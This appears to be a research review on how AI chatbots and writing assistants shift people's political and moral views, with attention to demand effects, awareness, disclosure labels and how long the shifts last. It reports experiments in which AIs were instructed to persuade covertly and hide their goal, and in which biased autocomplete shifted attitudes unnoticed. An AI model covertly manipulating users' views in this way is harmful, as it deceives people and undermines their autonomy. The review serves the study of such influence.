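Most direct tests in online surveys find little or no demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants. In one, people read about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, with or without an emphasis on free speech. Others tested whether people prefer news from outlets friendly to their party, and whether they are harsher on a welfare recipient described as lazy. Participants who were randomly chosen to be told the hypothesis were more likely to identify it later, but the experiments' effects were no larger among them.

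Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by 5, though the second increase was of borderline significance. The bonus had no detectable effect in two samples from a survey company, whose participants seemed less attentive. So some people can produce the result researchers want, but they don't seem to do it without being paid.

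Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. Their 2,254 participants played a money-sharing game, judged a moral dilemma or did an exercise intended to change their attitudes towards a group, and the researchers told some of them the hypothesis. This changed what participants believed about the study, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their choices, judgements or attitudes. The last two tasks resemble studies of AI advisers much more than most economic games do.

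Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, deliberately tried to produce wrong conclusions by using the strong wording to push the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. For example, people usually overvalue a 10% chance of winning $10 and undervalue a 90% chance. The team asked for lower valuations of the first lottery and higher valuations of the second, but the usual pattern remained. None of the real effects they tested disappeared or reversed, whether among students or in two online samples. However, where the true effect was zero, the requests created a false effect in the larger online samples. This matters for studies of ordinary advisers, whose influence may be close to zero.

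Evidence from psychology experiments in general is less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that manipulated what participants knew about the researchers' aims. On average, this moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to a shift of 0.46 away from it. The small average is therefore only weak evidence that the effect would be small in any particular design.

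In the most recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited. They consider good design normally sufficient and recommend estimating bounds on the effects where doubts remain. That seems a fair summary for short online surveys. However, their conclusion predates the large experiments on AI conversations, since their handbook chapter with an identical abstract dates from December 2024.

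### Whether this applies to conversations with an AI

No published study seems to have used the bounding method on conversations with an AI adviser, so nobody knows how much of the measured influence is due to demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson argue that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give when they meet participants, and that online surveys avoid these cues. A chatbot brings back some of that social contact, so we might expect larger demand effects than in ordinary surveys.

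The share of people who guess the hypothesis is probably higher too. For a worst-case calculation, Mummolo and Peterson identified participants who had guessed the purpose of one experiment without help. In the next experiment, the effect was 6 percentage points larger in this group than among the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Since the group made up 38% of the sample, demand would have inflated the overall effect by about 0.38 × 6 = 2.3 points. If everyone in a persuasion experiment can see which answer the researchers want, the inflation could be up to 6 points by the same reasoning, more than half of a 10-point influence. This is probably too pessimistic, because the difference was only 1 point when Mummolo and Peterson included people who had been told the hypothesis.

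Existing election experiments by Lin and colleagues also provide evidence against a large demand effect. The AIs had much less influence when they did not use facts or evidence, although participants could still see which candidate each AI supported. If demand was equally strong with and without facts, and the AIs without facts did not drive people away from their own candidates, demand can explain no more than the gap that remained without facts, which was 4.2 of the 10 points in Canada and 2.2 of the 9.9 in Poland. Neither assumption is certain, because people may feel more obliged to reward a chatbot that argues well, and one of the Polish AIs did reduce support for its candidate among that candidate's own supporters.

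In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting the AI to use facts shifted views more than prompting it to tell stories. Both prompts had the AI argue for the same stance, so a simple wish to please the researchers can't easily explain this difference either. That wish could still have added a similar amount to both measured shifts.

People's reported views shifted less when they knew that a chatbot was trying to persuade them, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). This is some evidence that participants weren't mostly giving the answer they thought was expected, because knowing the chatbot's aim should then have shifted their answers further. But they may also have taken the disclosure as a sign that the researchers hoped they would resist.

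A direct test would be feasible. Suppose a team wants to detect a 3-point response to the instructions, on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings. Adjusting for the first rating reduces the standard deviation to 25 × √0.36 = 15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the response, the team would then need about 390 people per group, or roughly 1,600 for the four groups needed for the bounds.

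#### Politeness towards the chatbot

The instructions change only what people think the researchers want, so the bounds would not measure politeness toward the chatbot. Someone who doesn't care about the researchers may still feel awkward contradicting a chatbot that has been patient with her. She may also want her rating to match something she typed during the conversation.

Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that the chatbot will never receive their ratings. They could also ask the second question in a separate survey with a different name and appearance. A smaller change in the separate survey would suggest that some of the reported change was politeness, although a delay before that survey would also give people time to forget the arguments.

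### Expressive responding and payment for correct answers

For questions of fact, researchers can discourage expressive answers by paying for correct ones. Suppose a woman believes that unemployment fell under a president she dislikes, but enjoys saying that it rose. If she is 90% sure that it fell and a correct answer earns $0.25, honesty increases her expected payment by

0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = $0.20

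She will answer honestly if saying that unemployment rose is worth less than 20 cents to her. If she is only 60% sure, an honest answer earns her only 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.4) = $0.05 more on average, so the payment does much less to encourage honesty in people who are uncertain.

Mummolo and Peterson cite a 2015 study by Bullock and colleagues in which small bonuses halved the gap between the factual beliefs reported by Democrats and Republicans. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore have come from people showing support for their party rather than reporting what they believed, though people who expect payment may also think harder about the question.

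To apply this to an AI adviser, researchers would randomly assign both the advice and the payment for correct answers. If the adviser changed factual answers by 12 points without payment and 7 points with it, expressive responding would be one explanation for the 5-point difference. The measured effect could also be larger with payment, if partisans learned something from the adviser that they would not admit unless paid. The payment has to be based on a source that participants accept. Otherwise they may report what they think the researchers believe, and the payment itself would create a demand effect.

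Paying people for correct answers doesn't work for questions of value, such as how much animal suffering matters, because there is no agreed correct answer. Paying for one particular answer would reward people for giving it whether or not they believed it, which is how Mummolo and Peterson's bonuses produced larger effects.

Researchers can discourage insincere answers by measuring choices that cost people money. Anyone can say that animal welfare is extremely important, but a person who doesn't care about it has a reason not to give money to an animal charity. In their comparison with professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues included real-money donations as one of their outcomes.

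### Signing a real petition

The most detailed check of this kind is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants rated their support for a real petition, such as one to protect trees or end the suffering of mother pigs. They then talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to persuade them to sign it without revealing that aim. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

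After rating the petition again, participants could sign it by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organization behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment and 19.7 in the 2026 one.

Participants in the 2025 experiment could also give away part of a bonus payment. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI gave the organization an average of 8 pence more. They also clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised money for it, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

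#### Attitudes and actions

The conversations also increased reported support, by 0.15 standard deviations in the 2026 experiment. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in 2025, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in 2026. Neither differed significantly from zero.

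Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes in 2026, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. Letting the AI choose among all the techniques produced the largest, 23.7 points. Leading people through a series of small verbal commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge, added 20.6 points. That strategy relies on people's wish to be consistent with what they have told the chatbot, a wish that can produce real signatures as well as distorted ratings.

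The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. With only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight strategies, the interval for a correlation of 0.18 is about −0.60 to 0.79. Signing rates also varied little between strategies. With 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could produce a spread of about 4.5 points among eight equally good strategies, and the observed spread was 7.5. The strategies did differ significantly, but noise in the estimates would make any correlation look weaker. The results rule out a very close link between the two effects, but not a moderate one.

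These correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so the people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

#### What the signatures imply about sincerity

The changes in attitude could have been sincere even though they did not predict signing. Someone may be convinced that a petition is right but not want to give out her email address, while someone who agreed with it all along may sign because the AI asked him to. Consistent with this, an exploratory analysis found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition before, and signing increased mainly among those who had. Political scientists call changing people's views persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilization.

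The results give some evidence that a wish to please does not explain everything. If the versions of the AI differed mainly in how strongly they made people want to please, the versions that raised reported support most should also have collected the most signatures, but they did not. Participants' reports of how much they had learned correlated closely with the changes in attitude (0.87 in 2025) but not with the changes in signing. People who wanted to be helpful might have exaggerated both their learning and their support, so this correlation is only moderate evidence that the changes in attitude were real.

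A signature on a petition is better evidence than a slider rating that the conversation had a real effect, but it doesn't prove sincerity. Participants signed during a paid study, minutes after an AI had urged them to, and the control group received no such request. Real stakes don't necessarily prevent demand effects. The 2017 working paper by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found little evidence that people responded less to the researchers' requests when their choices involved real money. The stakes in that work were small, as are the stakes of signing a petition.

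Researchers could deal with much of this by separating the action from the study. The organization behind the petition could write to all participants a week later, without mentioning the experiment, and count who signs. Participants would have to agree to such contact beforehand, in terms too general to reveal its purpose. Fewer people would probably sign, so the experiment would need to be larger, but those who did would have much less reason to sign as a favour to the researchers.

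## Shifts that people do not notice or do not blame on the AI

Someone can answer every question honestly and still be wrong about how an adviser affected their views. The man whose support for the meat tax rose from 30 to 50 might believe it was about 45 all along. He might know that his view changed but think he reached the new one on his own. Or he might believe the adviser gave him both sides, when it had only argued for the tax.

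Researchers need a different question for each of these failures, and something to check the answer against:

| What the person misses | Question to ask | What to check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Their view moved | What did you answer before the conversation? | Their recorded first answer |
| The adviser moved it | What would you think now if you hadn't had the conversation? | The average view in a randomized control group |
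| The adviser leaned one way | Which side did the adviser favour, if any? | Independent ratings of what it wrote to them |

The second check works for groups but not for individuals. Krügel and colleagues asked this kind of question about ChatGPT's moral advice and found that people underestimated its effect.

Asking people "Did this conversation change your mind?" is not a reliable way to measure the shift. To answer correctly, a person would have to remember their earlier view and know what they would think now without the conversation. People can miss a real change or report one that didn't happen. Suppose a conversation changes the views of 40 people out of 100. If 12 of them say it changed their mind, and 18 of the other 60 also say so because they found it interesting, the total is 30. That is close to 40, but most of the people who said yes had not changed their views. In *DeliberationBench*,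 44% of participants said that a chat had changed their views, but they may not be the same people whose views it had changed.

### Misremembering an earlier view

In a 1973 experiment, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked American high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing into small groups, each with a confederate who had prepared arguments for the other side. The confederates persuaded most of the students who had supported busing to oppose it.

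Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers and reminded them that the researchers could check. A control group remembered its answers accurately. Students who had changed their minds remembered views close to their new ones, and those who had originally supported busing recalled, on average, having opposed it. None of them said the discussion had changed their position.

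Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams found a similar bias with written arguments in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018). Participants reported whether they thought spanking was an effective way to discipline children, and in a later session read a one-sided text for or against it. Their beliefs changed more when the text contradicted them, and they tended to remember their first answers as closer to their current beliefs than they had been.

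The same method would work for AI advisers. In an invented example, an advised group rates a policy 40 on average and later 52, but remembers its first rating as 48. A control group goes from 40 to 41 and correctly remembers 40. The influence is 12 − 1 = 11 points, but an estimate based on participants' memories would be only (52 − 48) − (41 − 40) = 3 points. The second calculation also needs the control group, because people forget some of their answers even without any attempt to persuade them.

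### Defending a view one never held

People can also defend a view with reasons that did not lead them to it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. A hidden flap then reversed the wording of two statements, so someone who had agreed with one now appeared to agree with its opposite. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. Hall and Johansson call this choice blindness.

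Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the trick with political questions during a Swedish election campaign, in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013). They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, so that the total placed each person in the opposite camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the false total as their own. Many also argued for the altered answers. Some may have noticed the changes and been too polite to tell the interviewer in front of them, but politeness does not easily explain why so many defended the answers.

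Swapping someone's answers is very different from persuading them, so these percentages don't measure how often people misjudge an adviser's influence. They do show why asking people what led them to their view isn't enough. If the man says he supports the meat tax because he has always cared about animals, that may be true, or he may have come up with that explanation only when asked.

How people divide the credit also seems to depend on what they do while using the AI. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who used ChatGPT freely scored 0.42 on an index of self-serving explanations for their right and wrong decisions, compared with 0.21 for students who used it with a reflection exercise. The decisions had correct answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about political and moral views.

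### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI can shift someone's view without presenting an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues studied a writing assistant that suggests how to continue a sentence. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Suggestions appeared about 1.5 seconds after participants stopped typing, and participants could accept them word by word.

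People who wrote with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of those who had written with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The positive assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the negative one by 0.19.

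The team did not ask for opinions beforehand, because participants might then have felt committed to them. Instead, it asked at the end what they had believed before the task. The assistant had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. If that figure is comparable with the shift of about 20% in current opinions, participants would have failed to report roughly two thirds of the influence when describing how their opinions had changed. We would expect this if people adjust their memories to fit their new views, as the students in 1973 did.

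Most participants also seemed unaware of the assistant's bias. Only 10% of those who shared its opinion, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were not "reasonable and balanced". Participants who already agreed with the assistant were more likely to say that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument (about 34%, compared with 20% of those who disagreed).

#### The 2026 experiments

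Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues took this further in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The paper covers two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those who saw AI suggestions in favour of it ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so information alone is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

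Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Seeing the suggestions may therefore be enough to shift attitudes, but people who rejected every suggestion may have differed from the control group to begin with.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks before the writing task so that the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memories. The assistant, now using GPT-4, leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and votes for people with felony convictions, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Most participants again called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

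The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

The experiment may have been too small to detect a partial reduction in the assistant's influence. If the researchers split the 1,097 people evenly into four groups (no assistant, no warning, warning before and warning after), each had about 274. Assuming a retest correlation of 0.8 and an adjustment for earlier answers, a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. If the assistant moved people by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the 2023 experiment, a warning that halved its influence would make a difference of only 0.1, which the test would usually miss.

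### Noticing the bias in a chatbot

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people who notice a chatbot's bias can resist it. The 299 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each used a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no added bias, and were not told that it might be biased. They discussed unfamiliar topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, and acted as a city mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare.

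In the budget task, participants submitted a first allocation to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and then made a final one. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These figures are changes from the first allocation to the final one, but most of the comparisons with the unbiased chatbot were also significant.

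The budget changes may partly reflect people knowingly taking advice. In that task, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, compared with about 6% when they discussed the unfamiliar topics. Someone who asks how to spend an imaginary budget and follows the suggestion may know where the idea came from, and may not have changed their political views.

In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the participants who had a biased chatbot later said that it was likely or definitely biased. The chatbot's influence on them did not differ significantly from its influence on those who had not noticed. The experiment was too small to show that awareness offers no protection, although the result is sometimes read that way. Within one party and one direction of bias, it compared only about 25 people who noticed with about 21 who did not. Samples of that size can reliably detect only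 differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most effects of AI persuasion. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the lack of power.

The half of participants who noticed the bias were also not chosen at random. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot is more likely to notice its bias and also has more room to move towards its view, which could hide a real protective effect of noticing. To test whether awareness protects people, researchers have to tell a randomly chosen group of participants about the bias and not tell the rest.

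### Weak measures of awareness

The evidence that people don't notice an adviser's influence is weaker than the evidence that the influence exists. The survey item "reasonable and balanced" combines two questions, so a participant may agree because the suggestions were reasonable, even if she noticed they were one-sided. The item "inspired or changed my thinking and argument" has the same problem, since an assistant can inspire a sentence without changing the participant's mind.

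Some of the people who called the suggestions balanced may also have been right. When Jakesch and colleagues had people rate a sample of the suggestions, 86% of the full sentences supported the intended side, but only 62% of the suggestions that completed a sentence the participant had already begun did. Someone who kept starting sentences against the assistant's position could have seen a fairly mixed set. The team logged the suggestions each participant saw, so a better test would compare each person's answer with those suggestions.

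Researchers also need to know how often people report a bias that isn't there. False reports of this kind can be common. In the experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of the people who had seen no AI label later said that they had seen one. Suppose 54% of people with a biased chatbot call it biased, and so do 30% of people with a balanced one (an invented figure). If the 30% reflects a general readiness to say "biased", the share who really detected the bias is

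(0.54 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.34

So about a third noticed, not half.

The weakest approach is to infer unawareness from a measure of something else. The Hong Kong team, for example, found that people rated its persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable, and took this as a sign that they had not noticed the persuasion. But people can like a chatbot and still know that it is trying to persuade them.

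### When information reduces influence

Several experiments have found that telling people about an AI reduces its influence, at least in conversations. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an issue, such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation.

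Before the conversation, some participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added true information about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was 23% smaller with the milder message and 28% smaller, at 0.86 points, with the stronger one. Among people who firmly held the misconception at the start, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

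The 28% reduction is probably an underestimate. The experiment included only people who agreed at least moderately with a misconception, and it had no group that skipped the conversation. Some of the 1.20-point drop may therefore be regression to the mean, which a message about bias would not prevent. If regression to the mean accounted for 0.2 points of the drop in each group, the message reduced the conversation's influence from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34%.

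Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do had a larger effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it using facts and evidence. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by 6.3 points, about half as much, among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

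A general warning may help people resist persuasion even if they don't know what a particular chatbot is trying to do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people a short text explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, not yet peer reviewed, this warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side their chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference. The uncertainty on that comparison is about 3 points either way, as large as the effect of the warnings, so the extra detail could still matter.

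The headline figure of 48% also depends on how Orchinik and Rand average their results. When they pool the effects in points instead of percentages, the warning reduces the change by 2.06 points, which is only about 24% of the 8.42-point average change without a warning. The two calculations weight topics and experiments differently, so they can give different results. The warning seems to have reduced the AI's influence, but the claim that it halved that influence is less certain.

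#### Labels that name only the author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some read nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to the rise. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the rise by 0.11 points (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have reduced the rise by more than about a fifth.

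One possible reason labels on chatbots fail is that people already know they are talking with an AI. In the British disclosure experiment, 98% to 99% of participants knew this with or without a label. But this can't explain the result for written messages, because only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written theirs. Learning that the author is an AI seems to make little difference even when people didn't already know. The word "expert" in the label may have helped preserve the message's credibility, though, and a plainer label might do slightly more.

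### Why the results differ

The experiments that randomly assigned information differ in what they told people and in how people used the AI:

| Study | What people learned | How they used the AI | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote this | Read a message | None detected |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | This is an AI | Conversation | None detected |
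| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Its goal and instructions | Conversation | Cut by about half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It favours the other party | Conversation | Cut by 23% to 28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be prompted to persuade | Conversation | Cut by 24% to 48% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant is biased | Writing suggestions | None detected |

The best-supported explanation is that people resist when they have reason to suspect the AI's aims. Two of the experiments tested this directly by varying only the message. In the British experiment, the label worked only when it came with the chatbot's instructions. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group an even-handed notice that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and both partisan messages reduced persuasion significantly more. According to Scientific American, the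 warning in the writing experiment was about possible misinformation. Such a warning might lead people to check facts, but it gives them little protection against arguments that are true and one-sided.

The setting probably matters as well. In a conversation, a warned person can argue back, and many did. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued more, and participants in the British experiment reported more counterarguing after the full disclosure. A writing suggestion appears in the middle of someone's own sentence, with nobody to argue against. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or recall the AI's arguments more easily afterwards. A warning would not necessarily prevent any of these, and telling people about the bias after they finish writing is too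 late to change what they write.

Research on a different kind of task partly supports this. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI. In the first two, warnings reduced how much people copied the AI's errors. In the third, a general warning reduced the bias in decisions people later made alone, but did not stop them from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping.

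Demand effects could also explain some of the difference. In the writing experiments, unrelated questions hid the purpose, and only about 14% of participants in the 2023 study thought the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. But people who read a disclosure may think they are supposed to resist, which would make the disclosure look more protective than it is.

To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign both the setting and the message. Some people would write with AI suggestions and others would have a conversation with the AI. Within each group, some would see no message, some a warning about errors, and some a statement that the AI has instructions to persuade them. A separate survey could measure their views, to reduce demand effects. The experiment would need about 1,130 people in each of the six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that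 a message reduces influence by 0.1 standard deviations more in one setting than in the other, assuming a retest correlation of 0.8.

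## How long a shift lasts

Nearly all the influences described so far come from ratings that people gave within minutes of using an AI. An adviser that moves people for an afternoon matters less to an election than one that moves them for months, but Noels and colleagues found that few studies of AI persuasion contact their participants again. Those that do can report retention, the share of the immediate influence that is still measurable later:

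retention = later influence / immediate influence

Retention is the share of the adviser's initial influence that remains later, where influence is the difference between the advised group and a control group measured at the same time. Suppose both groups start with an average score of 50 on nuclear power. Right after the conversation, the advised group averages 62 and the control group 50. A month later, they average 56 and 52. Retention is (56 − 52) / (62 − 50) = 4/12, or 33%. Without the control group, the advised group would seem to have kept 6 of its 12 points, or 50%.

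Retention can be low even when people keep their new views. If the advised group stayed at 62 while news coverage raised the control group to 58, retention would also be 33%. The adviser would only have brought people sooner to a view that others reached without it.

### Why the ratio is imprecise

Retention compares two estimates of an effect, so it carries the errors of both. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which reflective conversations with an AI made participants more willing to admit they might be wrong. The paper gives a retention of 1.02 after 14 days, but that figure is imprecise. The effect was 0.187 scale points at both measurements, and the 95% confidence interval for the change between them runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by about half.

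The ratio is even less stable when the immediate influence is small. If an adviser's true immediate influence is 2 points with a standard error of 1, the estimate could easily be 0.5 or 3.5. If the later influence is 1 point, retention would then be 200% or 29%. For ordinary advisers, whose influence may be only a few points, it is safer to report the immediate and later influences in points, with their confidence intervals.

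In small groups, finding no significant decay is also weak evidence that a shift lasted. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who had talked with a chatbot that reasoned from moral rules lost part of their shift by the follow-up (p = 0.017), while those whose chatbot reasoned from consequences showed no significant loss (p = 0.116). Each group had only about 60 people, so these results don't show that one shift outlasted the other.

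### Steady decay or an early drop

A single follow-up can't show what happens next. Suppose an influence falls from 12 points to 4 in a month. It may be losing two thirds of its size every month, or it may have dropped to 4 within days and stopped there:

| | Immediately | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decay | 12 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Early drop to a plateau | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

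Both patterns show 33% retention at one month, but they have very different consequences for an election ten months away. To distinguish them, researchers need at least two follow-ups, preferably far apart.

### What can distort a follow-up

Outside events are the least troublesome distortion, because they usually affect both groups equally. But if a reactor accident pushed most people's support for nuclear power towards the bottom of the scale, the gap between the groups would shrink, and the adviser's influence would seem to fade faster.

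Remembering earlier answers can make a shift look more lasting than it is. A woman who remembers marking 62 may mark about 62 again to be consistent, even if the adviser's arguments no longer convince her. People in the control group who remember marking 50 may do the same, so comparing the groups doesn't remove the problem. The problem should be worse after ten days than after ten months. Asking new questions about the same view would help, since nobody would have an old answer to repeat.

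A follow-up survey can also affect later answers. A survey a week after the conversation may remind participants of the adviser's arguments and prolong the influence that researchers want to measure a month later. Researchers can test for this by randomly leaving some participants out of the earlier survey.

#### Bounds for people who drop out

Dropout is usually the most serious problem, since many people don't answer an invitation that arrives months later. Those who return may be the ones who enjoyed the conversation or agreed with the advice. Researchers can use Lee bounds to calculate how much this could bias the estimate.

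In an invented example, a team assigns ten people to an adviser and ten to a control group. Eight of the control group return, with an average rating of 50. All ten advised people return, with ratings of 35, 45, 50, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 85, an average of 60. The 10-point difference may not all be the adviser's influence, because two of the advised people may have come back only because of the conversation, and nobody like them returned from the control group.

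Nobody knows which two, so the team calculates the extremes:

- If they were the two highest, the other eight average 55, and the influence is 5 points.
- If they were the two lowest, the other eight average 65, and the influence is 15 points.

The influence on people who would have returned whichever group they were in is therefore between 5 and 15 points, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the conversation made nobody less likely to return. If it annoyed some people so much that they left and encouraged others to stay, the two groups could have equal return rates even though quite different people returned.

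Researchers can also fill in missing ratings with people's first ratings, as in the *Science* experiments and the follow-up to Lin and colleagues' American election experiment. This counts everyone who doesn't return as unmoved. If 60% of people return and the influence on them is 4 points, the average across everyone is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points.

### Two months after a debate about conspiracy theories

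*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence that a shift can last. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to them. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%. In the first of the two experiments, the team contacted participants again after ten days and after two months. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, the original 17% difference between the groups had not significantly diminished at two months.

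*Science* later issued a warning about the paper, which it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis did not screen participants as the paper described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Their summary still reports a reduction of about 20% that remained two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two experiments.

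The errors therefore don't seem to have created the effect, though the evidence that it lasted comes from one experiment. Shifts in political attitudes may not last as long. A conspiracy theory depends on factual claims, and someone who learns that a key claim is false may have no reason to believe the theory again. But people hear new arguments from both sides about taxes or immigration every week, and these could change their views again.

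### One month after a political conversation

Political shifts do seem to fade faster. In the first of the *Science* experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate influence remained, according to the July 2025 preprint. If the immediate influence was about 9 points, as the earlier figures for GPT-4o imply, people were still 3 to 4 points closer to the AI's position. The follow-up didn't include the models that the team later trained to be more persuasive, so it doesn't show whether those models' additional influence lasts.

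In the American election experiment, roughly a third of the influence remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. The initial gap between the two groups was 2.9 points, so a third is about 1 point.

Lin and colleagues also estimated how much of the later difference in candidate preference came through the immediate shift. This indirect effect was 0.72 points (0.43 to 1.16) even when they assumed that the effect had disappeared in everyone who dropped out, which makes dropout a less likely explanation for the result. But an indirect effect is weaker evidence of durability than a direct comparison of the two groups at follow-up, because it partly reflects the stability of people's own opinions.

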